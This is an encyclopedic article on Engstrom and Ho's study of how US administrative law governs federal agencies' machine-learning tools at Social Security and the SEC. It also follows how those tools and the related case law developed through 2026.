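# Engstrom and Ho's "Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State" (2020)

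## The article, the federal report behind it and the tools it examined

*Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State* (2020) is an article by David Freeman Engstrom and Daniel E. Ho, two professors at Stanford Law School. It appeared in the *Yale Journal on Regulation* (volume 37, page 800) and concerns US federal agencies that use machine learning to help decide who gets disability benefits or whom to investigate. Engstrom and Ho argue that administrative law, the mostly statutory law on how agencies must act, will do more to govern these tools than constitutional law, the focus of most earlier scholars. But they think that administrative law, as courts now apply it, will govern them unevenly. Courts can review some uses and perhaps not others, and it is unclear whether an agency must put an algorithm out for public comment before using it. They propose that agencies set aside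 a random set of cases for people to decide without the tool, a practice they call prospective benchmarking.

Engstrom and Ho begin with Sunnyvale, California, which in the 1990s was the Clinton administration's model of a government run on performance data. When its performance index fell, the city changed the weights, and when that failed it dropped the overall measure. By 1999 employees were quitting in large numbers. Engstrom and Ho conclude that new systems can erode accountability when administrators define their own measures and have no clear baseline for judging what they have gained from a technology.

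### What the law asks of an agency

A federal agency administers a field of law that Congress has assigned to it. The Social Security Administration (SSA), for example, pays disability benefits, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) polices the markets in shares and other investments. Agencies make rules, decide individual cases (adjudication) and choose whom to monitor, audit, investigate or charge (enforcement). The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946 governs this work. An agency that wants to issue a legislative rule, which has binding effect, must normally publish a proposal, take public comments and explain the final version, a procedure called notice and comment. An agency that decides a case after a formal hearing must state its findings and reasons. Courts can then review many agency actions, and under the arbitrary-and-capricious test they set aside those that lack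 a reasoned explanation. Lawyers call review *ex ante* when it happens before an agency applies a tool to a case, and *ex post* when it happens after the decision.

All of this involves giving reasons, which some machine learning models make difficult. Engstrom, Ho and colleagues explained why in *Government by Algorithm* (2020), the federal report from which the article grew. An older "expert system" follows if-then rules written by people, and a traditional statistical model has relatively few variables, but a modern model may combine hundreds or thousands. Even its engineers may be unable to tell how it reached a result, and if they can state the rule, it may not match any human idea of how the world works. Disclosing the source code and data does not solve this problem, because a person can see everything inside such a model and still not understand a decision.

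More complex models are harder to explain, and Engstrom and Ho limit their claim to "the most advanced forms of AI". Several of the tools they later describe are simple enough to explain.

Engstrom and Ho also define AI fairly narrowly, as any instance in which an agency "deploys models to learn from data with the goal of prediction". This makes AI a synonym for machine learning. The definition excludes software that merely processes applications digitally, as well as ordinary statistics aimed at finding causes. It also excludes the rule-based systems that many US states use to automate decisions on public benefits, although people had already sued states and their contractors over those systems. Engstrom and Ho note that these plaintiffs complained mainly of inadequate notice by post and harsh fines after very short deadlines, rather than of opaque models.

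### The report to the Administrative Conference

The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) is the federal agency that studies administrative procedure and recommends improvements. It commissioned the report *Government by Algorithm*, which came out in February 2020. Engstrom and Ho wrote the report with Catherine Sharkey of New York University and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then a justice of the Supreme Court of California.

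The first part of the federal report is a count of agencies' uses of machine learning. The research team started with a list of roughly 300 agencies and dropped those with fewer than 400 employees, along with active military and intelligence bodies. They searched public sources on the remaining 142 between January and August 2019 and found 157 uses at 64 agencies, or 45%. That share includes agencies that were only planning or piloting a tool; about a third of the uses were in full operation. About 7% of the agencies accounted for 70% of the uses. The SEC had ten and the SSA had seven.

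Agency staff had built 53% of the tools, a finding that Engstrom and colleagues contrasted with the academic preoccupation with private contractors. The team's computer scientists rated only 12% of the uses as high in sophistication. This much-quoted figure is uncertain because the public documents held too little technical detail to rate 61% of the uses. Among the uses that the team could rate, 31% were rated high.

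The second part of the report has seven case studies, ranging from border law enforcement to self-driving mail vehicles. Some readers count eight because one chapter pairs two agencies. The report already recommended benchmarking against a random sample of human decisions. For the article, Engstrom and Ho took two of the case studies, Social Security for adjudication and the SEC for enforcement, and added an argument, only sketched in the report, about how existing legal doctrine would treat each of them.

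The law professor Christopher Walker reviewed the report in September 2020 for Jotwell, an online journal in which legal scholars recommend new work, and called it "a massive contribution to the administrative law literature". Walker noticed that most of the agencies experimenting with machine learning had substantial resources, while under-resourced ones, such as those handling immigration and veterans' affairs, seemed to be doing little. An agency short of money may be tempted to buy a ready-made tool, or may be unable to afford even that. Walker therefore wanted more attention paid to another option in the report, borrowing, in which an agency works with non-commercial partners or another agency, or runs a competition.

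Walker's observation also limits how far one can generalise from the article. The SSA was further along than any other adjudicating agency, and the SEC was well ahead of most enforcement agencies. Both had built their tools in-house. An agency that buys a system from a vendor may know much less about how it works. Engstrom and Ho say they chose in-house tools because they could describe them in more detail.

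### Social Security: sorting, fast-tracking and checking disability claims

The SSA is probably the largest adjudication agency in the Western world. In 2016 it received more than 2.5 million disability claims, and almost 700,000 reached the hearing level. A state office makes the first decision. A claimant who loses can ask for reconsideration, then for a hearing before an administrative law judge (ALJ), an agency official with some independence from management, and finally for review by the agency's Appeals Council. The legal test has five steps: whether the claimant is working, whether the impairment is severe and lasting, whether it matches an official list, whether the claimant could still do past work, and whether the claimant could do any other work.

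ALJs apply this same test with very different results. In one region in 2018, one judge granted 8% of cases and another granted 98%. Because offices assign cases to their judges at random, Engstrom and Ho could compare the actual spread in grant rates with the spread that chance alone would produce, and the actual spread was far larger. Decades of quality control had not removed these differences, which the agency's machine learning tools might help to reduce.

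The Appeals Council's clustering tool addressed a side effect of random assignment. SSA staff had mapped about 2,000 possible paths through a disability case, and a random docket makes an adjudicator jump from one area of the law to another. The tool grouped similar cases using such facts as the claimant's age, impairments and state of origin. The agency could have used the groups to create specialist units, but there were concerns about uneven workloads. Each adjudicator therefore kept the same randomly drawn cases and received only a suggested order in which to take them. (Walker's review has the appeals going to specialised adjudicators, which is the version the agency did not adopt.)

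According to the article, the Appeals Council reported a 7% gain in productivity and 12.5% fewer errors. The ACUS report instead gives a 12% reduction in processing time and a 7.5% drop in cases that appeals judges returned to staff attorneys. The two pairs of figures may measure different things. Neither pair isolates the tool's effect, because staff chose whether to use it.

Quick Disability Determination (QDD) is used on new applications. A model scores each claim and picks out those where a grant is very likely and the medical evidence is easy to obtain. These claims go to a special unit in the state office, where people decide them quickly. The article's text dates the rule behind QDD to 2010, but its footnote cites the Federal Register of 31 March 2006. According to the ACUS report, the original 2006 rule required both an examiner and a medical expert to sign off on each decision. In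 2010 the SSA revised it so that an examiner could grant a claim without medical consultation, while a denial still required one. Engstrom and Ho see a possible unfairness in QDD because it covers only claims filed electronically, and the people who file them differ demographically from other applicants.

The SSA also tested a similar model at the hearing level. It used Naive Bayes, a simple method that treats each feature of a case as independent evidence, to predict which claimants would win in full. The agency used the score only to move promising cases up the queue, and adjudicators did not see it. The model marked 10% of cases as likely full grants, but on review, significantly fewer were granted in full.

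Insight, the most ambitious of the SSA's tools, checks draft decisions for mistakes. Kurt Glaze, an SSA attorney turned programmer, was its main developer. The software pulls the claimant's details from the case management system, analyses the text of the draft and runs more than 30 checks on it. Some are simple, such as whether the draft cites a nonexistent regulation. A harder one extracts what the claimant is still physically able to do, looks up the requirements of the relevant job in the Labor Department's *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, and flags any conflict. Many checks mix hand-written rules with trained classifiers, so parts of Insight arguably fall outside the article's definition of AI.

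The SSA included a flag only if it was accurate more than 80% of the time. Even so, if text-recognition software misreads an impairment, several false flags may follow. The job dictionary is another weakness, since it was last updated in the 1990s and lists occupations that hardly exist any more.

Internal SSA studies found that employees who used Insight spotted more errors and worked faster than those who did not. An April 2019 audit by the agency's inspector general was less favourable. Of the users surveyed, 80% thought the flags were accurate but only 30% thought the tool improved processing time, and the auditors told management to define measurable objectives for it. Engstrom and Ho also worry that a tool that flags departures from policy gives the agency's leadership more control over judges who are supposed to decide independently. Some loss of discretion is hard to avoid if a judge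 who grants 8% of claims and one who grants 98% are to move closer together, and the article does not resolve that tension.

### The SEC: finding suspicious traders and advisers

The SEC has far more firms and traders to watch than staff to watch them. At the end of 2018 its examiners were responsible for more than 13,200 investment advisers, about 10,000 funds and roughly 3,800 broker-dealers. Engstrom and Ho describe three tools that help staff decide where to look. (The ACUS report has a fourth, which searches companies' financial statements for signs of accounting fraud.)

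Two of the three tools look for insider trading, the use of confidential information to buy or sell shares. The Advanced Relational Trading Enforcement Metrics Investigation System (ARTEMIS) focuses on repeat offenders. The Abnormal Trading and Link Analysis System (ATLAS) focuses on first-time offenders, who are thought to be harder to find.

1. Companies must file a Form 8-K when something important happens outside their regular reports, such as a takeover or the dismissal of a chief executive. Software sorts these filings by type of event.
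2. A second model, which learns from labelled examples, flags events that may deserve a closer look.
3. An SEC examiner reviews the flags. If the trading around a company's shares seems to warrant it, the examiner sends brokers a "bluesheet" request, which obliges them to hand over the details of who traded, when and at what price.
4. The tool compares these trades with the data from all earlier bluesheet requests and marks the outliers.

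ATLAS uses the same bluesheet data as ARTEMIS but finds outliers differently. ARTEMIS uses unsupervised anomaly detection, which searches for trades that do not fit the general pattern without anyone labelling past trades as legal or illegal. ATLAS uses a one-class support vector machine, a model that is trained on examples of a single kind and draws a boundary around them. The SEC trains it on people who lost money on a trade and then applies it to people who made money. Someone with inside information seldom loses, so the losing trades serve as examples of honest behaviour. Over time, winners should not look very different from losers, so a winner who falls outside the boundary is suspicious.

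ATLAS relies on about half a dozen hand-made features, which SEC staff described as intuitive but the agency has not disclosed. Engstrom and Ho suggest that they might include how often a person trades in the company's shares and how much time passed between the trade and the announcement. The model is fairly simple, but outsiders cannot inspect it because the features are secret. Agencies defend such secrecy as a protection against gaming. It differs from the obstacle that complex models pose, because the SEC could end it by publishing the features.

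When SEC staff tested ATLAS on old cases, it picked out all or nearly all proven instances of insider trading. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because investigators had already caught those instances, and a tool could find all of them while also flagging many innocent people.

The remaining tool analyzes Form ADV, the annual disclosure that investment advisers file. It converts the PDF into text, groups the documents by topic without any prior labels, and then rates each adviser as high, medium or low risk using a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. The SEC trains the forest on past filings by advisers it had referred to its enforcement arm. Staff receive the names of the high-risk advisers. They also receive a rough measure of how much each feature counted, partly because they were unwilling to act on a rating alone.

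### Why past enforcement is a poor teacher

A model trained on referrals predicts which advisers the SEC would have referred in the past. Those are the advisers who break the law only to the extent that earlier staff looked in the right places. Suppose that examiners had always concentrated on one type of misconduct. The model would give high ratings to advisers with the features associated with it, staff would examine those advisers and find some violations, and the new referrals would go into the next round of training. A different type of misconduct, which nobody was looking for, would never enter the data. Engstrom and Ho compare this with predictive policing, where researchers have described a "runaway feedback loop" in which a model sends police to certain neighbourhoods, the arrests there go back into the model, and it sends police to the same neighbourhoods again, even if crime is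 spread at random.

ARTEMIS and ATLAS have a related defect. SEC staff make bluesheet requests because they already suspect something, so the agency's trading data is neither complete nor random. The tools therefore compare a new trade with others that once attracted suspicion rather than with the market as a whole, which would be the useful comparison.

The US tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service, has historically handled the problem by auditing some taxpayers at random, so it can see what cheating looks like among people nobody suspected. The SEC has no such data. In 2016 it approved a consolidated audit trail, a database of every order and trade in US shares and options, with an estimated 58 billion records a day. Access to it would give ARTEMIS and ATLAS a proper comparison group, but it would not show which trades were illegal, so the SEC would still lack reliable labels. Offenders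 also change their methods. Engstrom and Ho give the example of tax shelters, where advisers design a new scheme once the authorities learn to recognise the old one. A model trained on the old scheme will catch the new one only if it is similar enough.

### The tools since 2020, and "auto-complete for law"

Engstrom and Ho also expected that Social Security adjudicators would soon see a predicted probability of a grant beside each case. In the medium run, software would pull the important facts out of medical files, which staff at the time had to read as page images. The most ambitious step, which they called "auto-complete for law", would be a language model that predicts a decision's wording, legal authority and evidence. They imagined an SEC counterpart that would automate an investigation from the first inquiry letter to the filing of charges.

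Federal agencies now publish yearly inventories of their AI systems, and these have grown greatly. Brookings, in *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government*, counted more than 3,600 uses at 41 agencies for 2025. That figure is only loosely comparable with the 157 uses found in 2019, because agencies now report their own systems, while Engstrom and colleagues had to search for them from outside. Some proportions have changed little. AI Analytics, using the government's data file for *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, counted 1,040 of the 3,611 systems as in operation, or 29%, compared with a third in 2019. The CIO Council's *AI in Action*, an undated summary of an earlier inventory, put the share of tools built in-house at about half.

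The Social Security Administration was still using QDD and Insight some years after the article appeared. The inventory that the Social Security Administration (2024) published in January 2024 listed both and described the QDD model as one that the agency "routinely refines". It also listed a process that refers cases to ALJs or senior adjudicators for priority review, which resembles the old hearing-level pilot. For 2025 the agency reported 33 systems, of which 17 support service delivery and benefits processing. Because these totals do not name the systems, they do not confirm that QDD and Insight are still in use in 2026, though that is likely. It is unclear what happened to the clustering tool.

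The medium-run forecast has largely come true at Social Security. *Using artificial intelligence to support disability claim processing*, from the federal Technology Modernization Fund, describes the fund's support for improvements to the Intelligent Medical-Language Analysis Generation tool, which the agency uses on medical records. In August 2026 an official told Robles, for *Social Security expands electronic health record sharing to speed up disability claims adjudication*, that the agency could obtain complete, structured records "within seconds or minutes". Engstrom and Ho had in mind this move from page images to a standard electronic format. But the agency's AI page, *Super intelligence at Social Security* (the agency now uses that phrase for AI), describes its strategy and links to its inventory without mentioning any system that writes benefit decisions. The strategy is still open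 to change, and in August 2026 the agency issued a *Request for Information (RFI)* inviting public comments on it by 28 September.

ARTEMIS is the SEC tool with the best evidence of continued use. Askanazi, Song and Martynova (2026) named it in January 2026 as one of the agency's market surveillance programs. The Congressional Research Service (2025) reported that the SEC had listed 30 uses of AI for 2024, including the detection of potentially manipulative trading, which could also describe ATLAS. The SEC set up a task force in August 2025 to speed up adoption, but its AI page, last updated on 6 October 2026, names no individual tools, so it is unclear whether ATLAS and the Form ADV model are still in use. The page also doesn't mention any investigation that is fully automated from inquiry letter to charges. Askanazi and colleagues describe automation as an aid to human investigators, which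 is how the SEC's tools worked when Engstrom and Ho examined them.

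## Challenging an agency's algorithm under existing administrative law

If someone sues over benefits lost because of a government algorithm, Engstrom and Ho expect judges to turn to administrative law before asking whether the government violated the Constitution by taking away property without due process. US courts normally avoid a constitutional question when they can settle the case on another ground, often a statute. Engstrom and Ho also share the legal scholar Danielle Citron's concern about how courts apply due process. A court weighs what extra procedure would cost and achieve in the case at hand, so it may overlook that one expensive examination of a tool could improve thousands or millions of later decisions.

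Administrative law does better only if someone can get a court to examine the tool. Engstrom and Ho consider who might try and find that most would fail. Some agency officials seem to have planned for this, since interviews for the ACUS report confirmed that they had piloted tools with protection from the courts in mind.

### Claimants seeking benefits

QDD is Social Security's model for fast-tracking disability claims that are likely to be granted. A claimant who benefits from it has nothing to complain about and probably lacks standing, which requires a plaintiff to show a concrete harm that a court can remedy. A claimant whom the model passes over and the agency later refuses can sue, but the lawsuit will be about the refusal. The model affected only how quickly the claim moved, and proving that it made a mistake would not prove that the claimant is disabled.

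Courts also disregard harmless errors. In *Webb v. Colvin* (2013), a claimant in Texas complained that an administrative law judge had refused to consider treating the case as "critical", which would have sped it up. The judge had misunderstood the agency's manual, but the court rejected the complaint because the mistake had not affected the decision on benefits. Engstrom and Ho expect courts to treat Quick Disability Determination (QDD) the same way.

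The most promising plaintiff is someone whom the model passed over but who eventually won benefits, because this is the person the model is most likely to have misclassified. Back pay eventually makes up the lost benefits, but until it arrives the claimant has to borrow or go without, and that hardship may be enough for standing. The claimant would then face the Supreme Court's test in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), under which judges balance the private interest, the likely value of more procedure and the cost to the government. A judge may think the interest in earlier payment is small because of the back pay. Letting every applicant question the model, with experts at the hearings, would be expensive. An individual claimant also has little reason to pay for a correction that would mostly help other people.

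Claimants could instead ask a court to apply the arbitrary-and-capricious test to QDD, the clustering tool, or Insight. The harmless-error problem should be smaller for Insight, because a false flag on a draft decision could change the outcome. But the court would have to understand the software well enough to judge it.

### People who want more enforcement

Suppose investors think the SEC's risk model overlooks a certain type of fraud. *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) would be an obstacle to challenging the model in court. In that case, opponents of the death penalty wanted the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to act against prison officials who used drugs for lethal injections, arguing that the drugs were not "safe and effective" for that purpose (Engstrom 2024, *The Automated State*). The FDA refused, and the Supreme Court held that courts should presume such refusals to be unreviewable. Lower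 courts have extended the principle to decisions about monitoring.

The main exception comes from *Dunlop v. Bachowski* (1975) and applies when Congress has told an agency that it "shall enforce" a law and supplied a standard for doing so. The statute in that case requires the Secretary of Labor to sue if there is probable cause to believe that a violation affected a union election. Under such a statute, a court could make an agency explain how its enforcement algorithm works, perhaps down to the exact specification. But these statutes are rare. A federal appeals court also held in *Corner v. Harris* (2013) that the Secretary must give a complainant reasons but not access to the agency's files. Courts may also intervene when an agency abandons enforcement altogether, but not merely because it uses a tool to shorten its list of targets.

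The opinion in *Chaney* supports two readings of why judges don't review an agency's decision not to act against an offender. The first is that the agency knows better than judges how to spend a limited budget. On that reading, using an algorithm to help spend it doesn't make the decision any more reviewable. The second is that nobody can reliably reconstruct why officials left a particular offender alone, so judges have nothing definite to review.

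Paradoxically, the second reading would give an agency that wanted to stay out of court a reason to prefer a model it could not explain. The designers of an algorithm usually have to write down an objective function, a formula for what the tool should maximise. This turns an investigator's unspoken weighing of factors into a rule that a judge can examine. But a complex model that processes text may make the grounds for a decision even harder to reconstruct than a human investigator's. Courts could then review the intelligible tool but not the opaque one.

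This paradox is weaker than it looks, because even when a model is opaque, the agency has chosen its objective, its training data and the score at which a case gets attention. A judge could review those choices without knowing how the model scored any particular firm. Engstrom adds that digital records can reveal error rates and patterns of enforcement, which would help a court compare an agency's conduct with what its statute requires.

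The paradox arises only if courts adopt the second reading, and they have mostly moved away from it. In 2018 the federal appeals court in Washington refused to review the Federal Election Commission's dismissal of a complaint because the commission had cited limited resources, even though the statute expressly allowed suits over such dismissals. After Engstrom and Ho wrote, the Supreme Court made enforcement decisions still harder to challenge in *United States v. Texas* (2023), holding that people who face no prosecution themselves generally lack standing to contest prosecution policy.

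### People whom an agency investigates

By contrast, courts presume that the target of an enforcement action can seek review of the agency's decision, but normally only once that decision is final. In *FTC v. Standard Oil* (1980), the Supreme Court held that the Federal Trade Commission's decision to issue a complaint against an oil company was not a final action, so the company could not challenge it immediately. The Court had described the costs of defending against such proceedings in 1938 as "part of the social burden of living under government", and it did not count the company's expenses as a legal injury.

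An investment adviser whom the SEC's model wrongly rates as high risk must go through the whole proceeding. If the adviser has done nothing wrong and wins, the case is over, and the court has no reason to ask how the SEC chose the firm, even though an innocent target has the stronger grievance. The court also cannot award the adviser the cost of the defence. If the adviser has broken the law and loses, the APA allows the adviser to object to the earlier steps, including the use of the model, but the court can treat a bad method of finding a real offender as harmless error.

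Other remedies are no better. The Federal Tort Claims Act, which lets people sue the federal government for damages, excludes claims about discretionary functions, even if an official abused the discretion. A claim of selective prosecution requires proof of discriminatory purpose, and showing that a worse offender escaped prosecution is not enough.

### Treating the algorithm as a rule

A challenger could also argue that an agency made a rule when it adopted the tool. If that rule is legislative, the agency should have put it through notice and comment. To decide whether a rule is legislative, courts ask whether it binds the agency's own staff, whether it substantially alters the rights and interests of the people it covers, and how much it adds to the statute and earlier rules. Judges have described the distinction between legislative and other rules as "enshrouded in considerable smog",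 and the results are hard to predict.

Engstrom and Ho illustrate this with two decisions of the federal appeals court in Washington, both about the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). In *McLouth Steel v. Thomas* (1988), the EPA used a model to predict a company's levels of hazardous waste. It argued that the model was only one of many tools and did not determine the outcome. The court agreed that staff kept some discretion but still found that the model was a legislative rule. In *Association of Irritated Residents v. EPA* (2007), the agency had promised livestock farms that it would not bring enforcement actions while it developed a method for measuring their emissions. This promise left the agency no discretion, but the court refused to call the agreements a rule, because otherwise almost every settlement between an agency and a company would be one.

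The two decisions are easier to reconcile than Engstrom and Ho suggest, because a settlement binds an agency towards the companies that sign it, while a model applies to everyone whose case the agency runs through it. An algorithm is much more like the EPA's model, so *McLouth*, which favours the challenger, is the closer precedent.

QDD shows how little notice and comment may achieve even when it takes place. Social Security published a proposal because it had to amend its procedural rules. The only details it gave about the model were that it would score claims using "such factors as medical history, treatment protocols, and medical signs and findings", and that claims with a "high degree of probability" of disability would qualify. It is unclear whether the law required more. The score moves cases out of ordinary review and brings some people their money sooner, which suggests a legislative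 rule. But people still make the decisions, the conditions for benefits are unchanged, and back pay covers the delay, which suggests otherwise.

In the 1970s the Social Security Administration used notice and comment to adopt a chart, known as "the grid", that converts facts about a claimant into a finding on disability. The Supreme Court upheld it in *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983). Engstrom thinks the current Court would probably also accept an opaque model for deciding benefits, if the agency had described its data and general approach during notice and comment. The public would then have a description of the system but no explanation of any individual decision.

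Ordinary software can raise the same issue. *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules*, by the data scientist Talbert (2026), describes eCAT, a program that disability examiners must use. It Takes examiners through the five-step test on a series of screens and generates the explanation that judges later read. If the screens leave no room for a permissible line of reasoning, the record will omit that reasoning, and a court will not know to ask about it. Talbert's stronger example is a risk assessment used by Immigration and Customs Enforcement. The agency removed "release" from the program's possible recommendations without formal rulemaking, and one study estimated that this halved releases. Both programs bind staff more plainly than QDD does, though Talbert cites no ruling that treats either one as a legislative rule.

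A challenger who establishes that a tool is a rule may also ask for review before the agency enforces it. Under *Abbott Laboratories v. Gardner* (1967), the dispute must be fit for a court to decide and waiting must cause hardship. To be fit, the dispute must raise a purely legal question and the agency's decision must be final, as it is once a tool is past the pilot stage. Whether an algorithm's encoded rule matches the statute is arguably a purely legal question, but how far staff rely on the algorithm's output is partly a question of fact. Hardship usually means that a rule forces people to change their behaviour at once or risk serious penalties. Drug companies can show this more easily than most because they fear bad publicity. A trader would find it harder to show that ATLAS, whose features are secret, has forced any change.

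### What a court can find out

A court that does hear a challenge needs information about the algorithm, and Engstrom and Ho describe five obstacles to getting or using it. One is secrecy law. A vendor can claim its code as a trade secret, and an agency that writes its own enforcement software can rely on the law-enforcement exemption in the Freedom of Information Act. Code is also of limited use without the training data, and the Privacy Act protects the personal files that make up that data at Social Security.

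The remedy is another obstacle, because litigants want a court to correct the error in their own case, and doing so may leave the cause of the error in place. Engstrom and Ho's example is *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, a state case about disabled people who received care at home through Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. Until 2015, nurses decided how many hours of care each person needed. The state then announced a merger of two programmes and began using an algorithm instead. Kevin De Liban, a legal aid lawyer, obtained the algorithm as a 21-page printout that was extremely difficult to examine. In 2018 a trial court found that the state had broken the law by failing to notify people of the change, and stopped it from using the algorithm.

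Engstrom and Ho conclude that the court fell back on a procedural defect because courts and litigants lack the capacity to deal with such tools. The case also supports a more hopeful conclusion, because the order stopped the algorithm for everyone, which a ruling on one person's hours would not have done, and the plaintiffs did not have to show what was wrong with the formula. The tool was also crude. Engstrom later wrote that the software behind many such scandals consisted of if-then steps that people without programming experience could piece together from a printout. The Arkansas plaintiffs seem to have been held back more by a lack of time and expert help than by the lack of an explainable model.

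Models also change. The SEC's training data for its Form ADV model grows with each new referral to the enforcement arm, so the version the public comments on may differ from the one the agency uses a year later. An error that harmed one firm may be gone by the time a judge reviews the model.

Outsiders can't easily see how much staff rely on an algorithm. A Social Security adjudicator with a heavy caseload and a production quota may approve whatever a model recommends, while the file shows a human decision. Grant rates would then become more consistent, and the agency could present this as progress against arbitrary judging. A report for ACUS (December 2024) likewise warned that human review of automated decisions "is not always meaningful". Hidden reliance also matters for the law on rules, because an agency can point to the person who signs the decision to argue that the tool isn't binding.

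The remaining obstacle is opacity. If a model's engineers can't explain it, neither the public, with 60 days to comment, nor a judge is likely to be able to.

### Whether opacity matters to a judge

The legal scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lehr think an algorithm's opacity need not make an agency's action unlawful. In their view, the APA has never required courts to look into officials' minds, and an agency can defend a model by describing its purpose, design and test results. *Machine Rulemaking*, a student Note in the *Harvard Law Review* (2025), tests this view on three hypothetical rules and partly agrees. According to the Note, an agency could probably pass the arbitrary-and-capricious test with such evidence, but passing would not always show that the agency had acted rationally.

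In *Alaska v. Lubchenco* (2011), a federal court reviewed a conventional model that projected the decline of beluga whales in an Alaskan inlet. The Note compares this model with machine learning. Each variable in the whale model stood for something real, such as deaths from killer whales, so the judge could consider whether the assumptions were reasonable. With a machine learning model, the judge might have to decide whether the engineers chose a suitable optimisation method. Courts usually defer to agencies on technical predictions, partly because agencies know their fields. But the Note questions whether the FDA's knowledge of drugs makes it an expert on building models.

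A reasonable design can also go wrong later. In one hypothetical, Social Security adopts a careful model that eventually delays only claims from people named Daniel. A court reviewing the design when the agency adopted the rule would have found nothing wrong. The Note therefore favours duties that continue after adoption, such as annual reports of error rates.

The Note is about rulemaking, so it says little about how the SEC chooses its targets. For benefits, though, the outlook for challengers looks worse in light of its argument. Engstrom and Ho describe how hard it is to bring an algorithm before a court, and the Note suggests that an agency with decent paperwork would often win even if a challenger got that far. Engstrom agrees in his essay that the test is undemanding, and quotes a standard under which a model need only fall "within the range of scientific defensibility".

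### Adapting the law instead of replacing it

Engstrom nevertheless expects most disputes over government algorithms to be "litigated, not legislated". Legislators struggle to define what they want to regulate; a New York City task force spent weeks debating whether its remit included Excel. Legislators also disagree about whether automation does more harm than good, since the human decisions it replaces can be biased too. Engstrom and Haim (2023), in *Regulating Government AI and the Challenge of Sociotechnical Design*, had already argued that the most worrying feature of government AI is its spread into areas where officials have wide discretion and the law has long allowed weak accountability. On this view, much of the secrecy comes from legal rules designed to shield enforcement decisions before anyone automated them.

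Engstrom and Ho consider how judges might adapt existing doctrine. Judges could relax *Chaney*, which presumes that courts can't review an agency's decision not to enforce. Doing so for all enforcement would lead to many more lawsuits, and doing so only for algorithms would discourage agencies from using good ones. Judges could also treat an algorithm as a legislative rule, which requires notice and comment, when it dictates a decision but not when it only advises. This would change doctrine the least, but *McLouth* fits the distinction awkwardly. The EPA said there that its model was one of many tools, and the court still required notice and comment. This approach would also make models harder to update, because the agency would have to repeat notice and comment to change them.

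The third possibility is to reward good practice. Engstrom and Haim found that most oversight examines a system at a single point, either before the agency starts using it or after it has caused harm, while the important choices come in between. Courts could defer to an agency's automated reading of the law if the agency had designed and tested the tool with care. But in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that judges must use their own judgment on whether an agency has stayed within its statutory authority. The decision ended *Chevron* deference, under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Engstrom concedes that his proposal now has less legal support and might have to rely on a weaker doctrine that gives an agency's view only as much weight as its reasoning justifies.

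*Loper Bright* may help some challengers. If an algorithm encodes an interpretation of the law, a judge should now decide independently whether that interpretation is correct. But this helps only people who can get into court, and *Loper Bright* does not remove the barriers in *Chaney* or *Standard Oil*.

### The humanities grants and ChatGPT

On 7 May 2026, a federal court in New York addressed an agency's use of a language model. In April 2025 the government had cancelled more than 1,400 National Endowment for the Humanities grants, worth over $100 million. Staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting project led by Elon Musk, had used ChatGPT to find grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). One testified, the Miami Herald reported, that he had not defined "DEI" in his prompts and did not know how ChatGPT interpreted the term. The answers went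 into a spreadsheet alongside the agency staff's recommendations.

Judge Colleen McMahon ruled for the grant recipients. According to CBS News, she found that the terminations violated the First Amendment and the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, and that DOGE officials had no statutory authority to make them. Feldesman's *Federal Court Orders Reinstatement of More Than 1,400 NEH Grants Terminated* (2026) reports that she ordered the agency to restore the grants.

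These grounds do not include the arbitrary-and-capricious test, so the case is poor evidence for Engstrom and Ho's prediction that the APA would be the main basis for challenging agencies' algorithms. The judge decided constitutional questions even though she also found that the officials lacked statutory authority. But the facts were unusual. The government had selected grants by their subject matter, which made the free-speech claim strong, and cancelling a grant is a definite act with an obvious victim. Unlike someone challenging ARTEMIS or the Form ADV model, the plaintiffs did not have to overcome *Chaney* or *Standard Oil*.

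The case is more informative about hidden reliance on a tool. Testimony revealed how staff wrote the prompts and used the answers, and the plaintiffs could win without anyone explaining how ChatGPT works. The court also found that DOGE officials "exercised decisive authority" over which grants to end (quoted in SDNY Blog's *The Devil Made Me Do It Defense Rejected*). A Social Security claimant would need similar evidence to show that an adjudicator had simply followed a model, and a routine benefits appeal is much less likely to produce it.

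## Changing the procedures and setting up oversight inside the agency

Existing doctrine leaves most challengers with no way to question a tool, so Engstrom and Ho ask how the law might change. Courts, Congress and agencies could adapt the APA's procedures, or an agency could set up a board to oversee its own tools. They think both would help but neither would be enough.

### When the public should comment on a tool

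Current law does not settle when an algorithm counts as a legislative rule and so needs notice and comment. Engstrom and Ho suggest three factors for courts and agencies to consider. One is how much discretion people keep, since more discretion weakens the case for notice and comment. An official's signature does not by itself show discretion. The staff who review the claims that QDD selects, for example, need the time and independence to disagree with the model, or it will bind them in practice.

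The threshold score at which a tool flags a case also affects how much is left to staff judgment. Suppose a model estimates the probability that each of 1,000 investment advisers is breaking the law, and 100 of them are. If staff examine everyone who scores above 20%, they might examine 200 advisers and catch 80 offenders, but they would also examine 120 honest advisers (false positives) and miss 20 offenders (false negatives). With a threshold of 80%, they might examine only 40 advisers, of whom 34 are offenders and six are honest, and miss 66 offenders. At a threshold of zero, staff examine everyone, as if they had no model. As the threshold approaches 100%, less is left to their judgment, because they are unlikely to look at the cases the model doesn't flag.

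The right threshold depends on how much worse it is to miss an offender than to trouble an honest adviser, so data alone cannot determine it. Engstrom and Ho think public comment may be most useful here. The same problem arises with QDD. A low threshold would put more claims on the fast track, but it could draw staff away from the other claims and make those claimants wait longer.

Another factor is whether the tool shifts benefits or burdens between groups. Since QDD leaves out paper claims, Engstrom and Ho would want to know how the people who file them differ in age, race, gender and location. The agency might then spend some of what QDD saves on a comparable service for paper filers. Outsiders can also suggest technical improvements. For instance, researchers on predictive policing have proposed limiting feedback loops by adding a new arrest to the training data only if the model had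 not predicted it.

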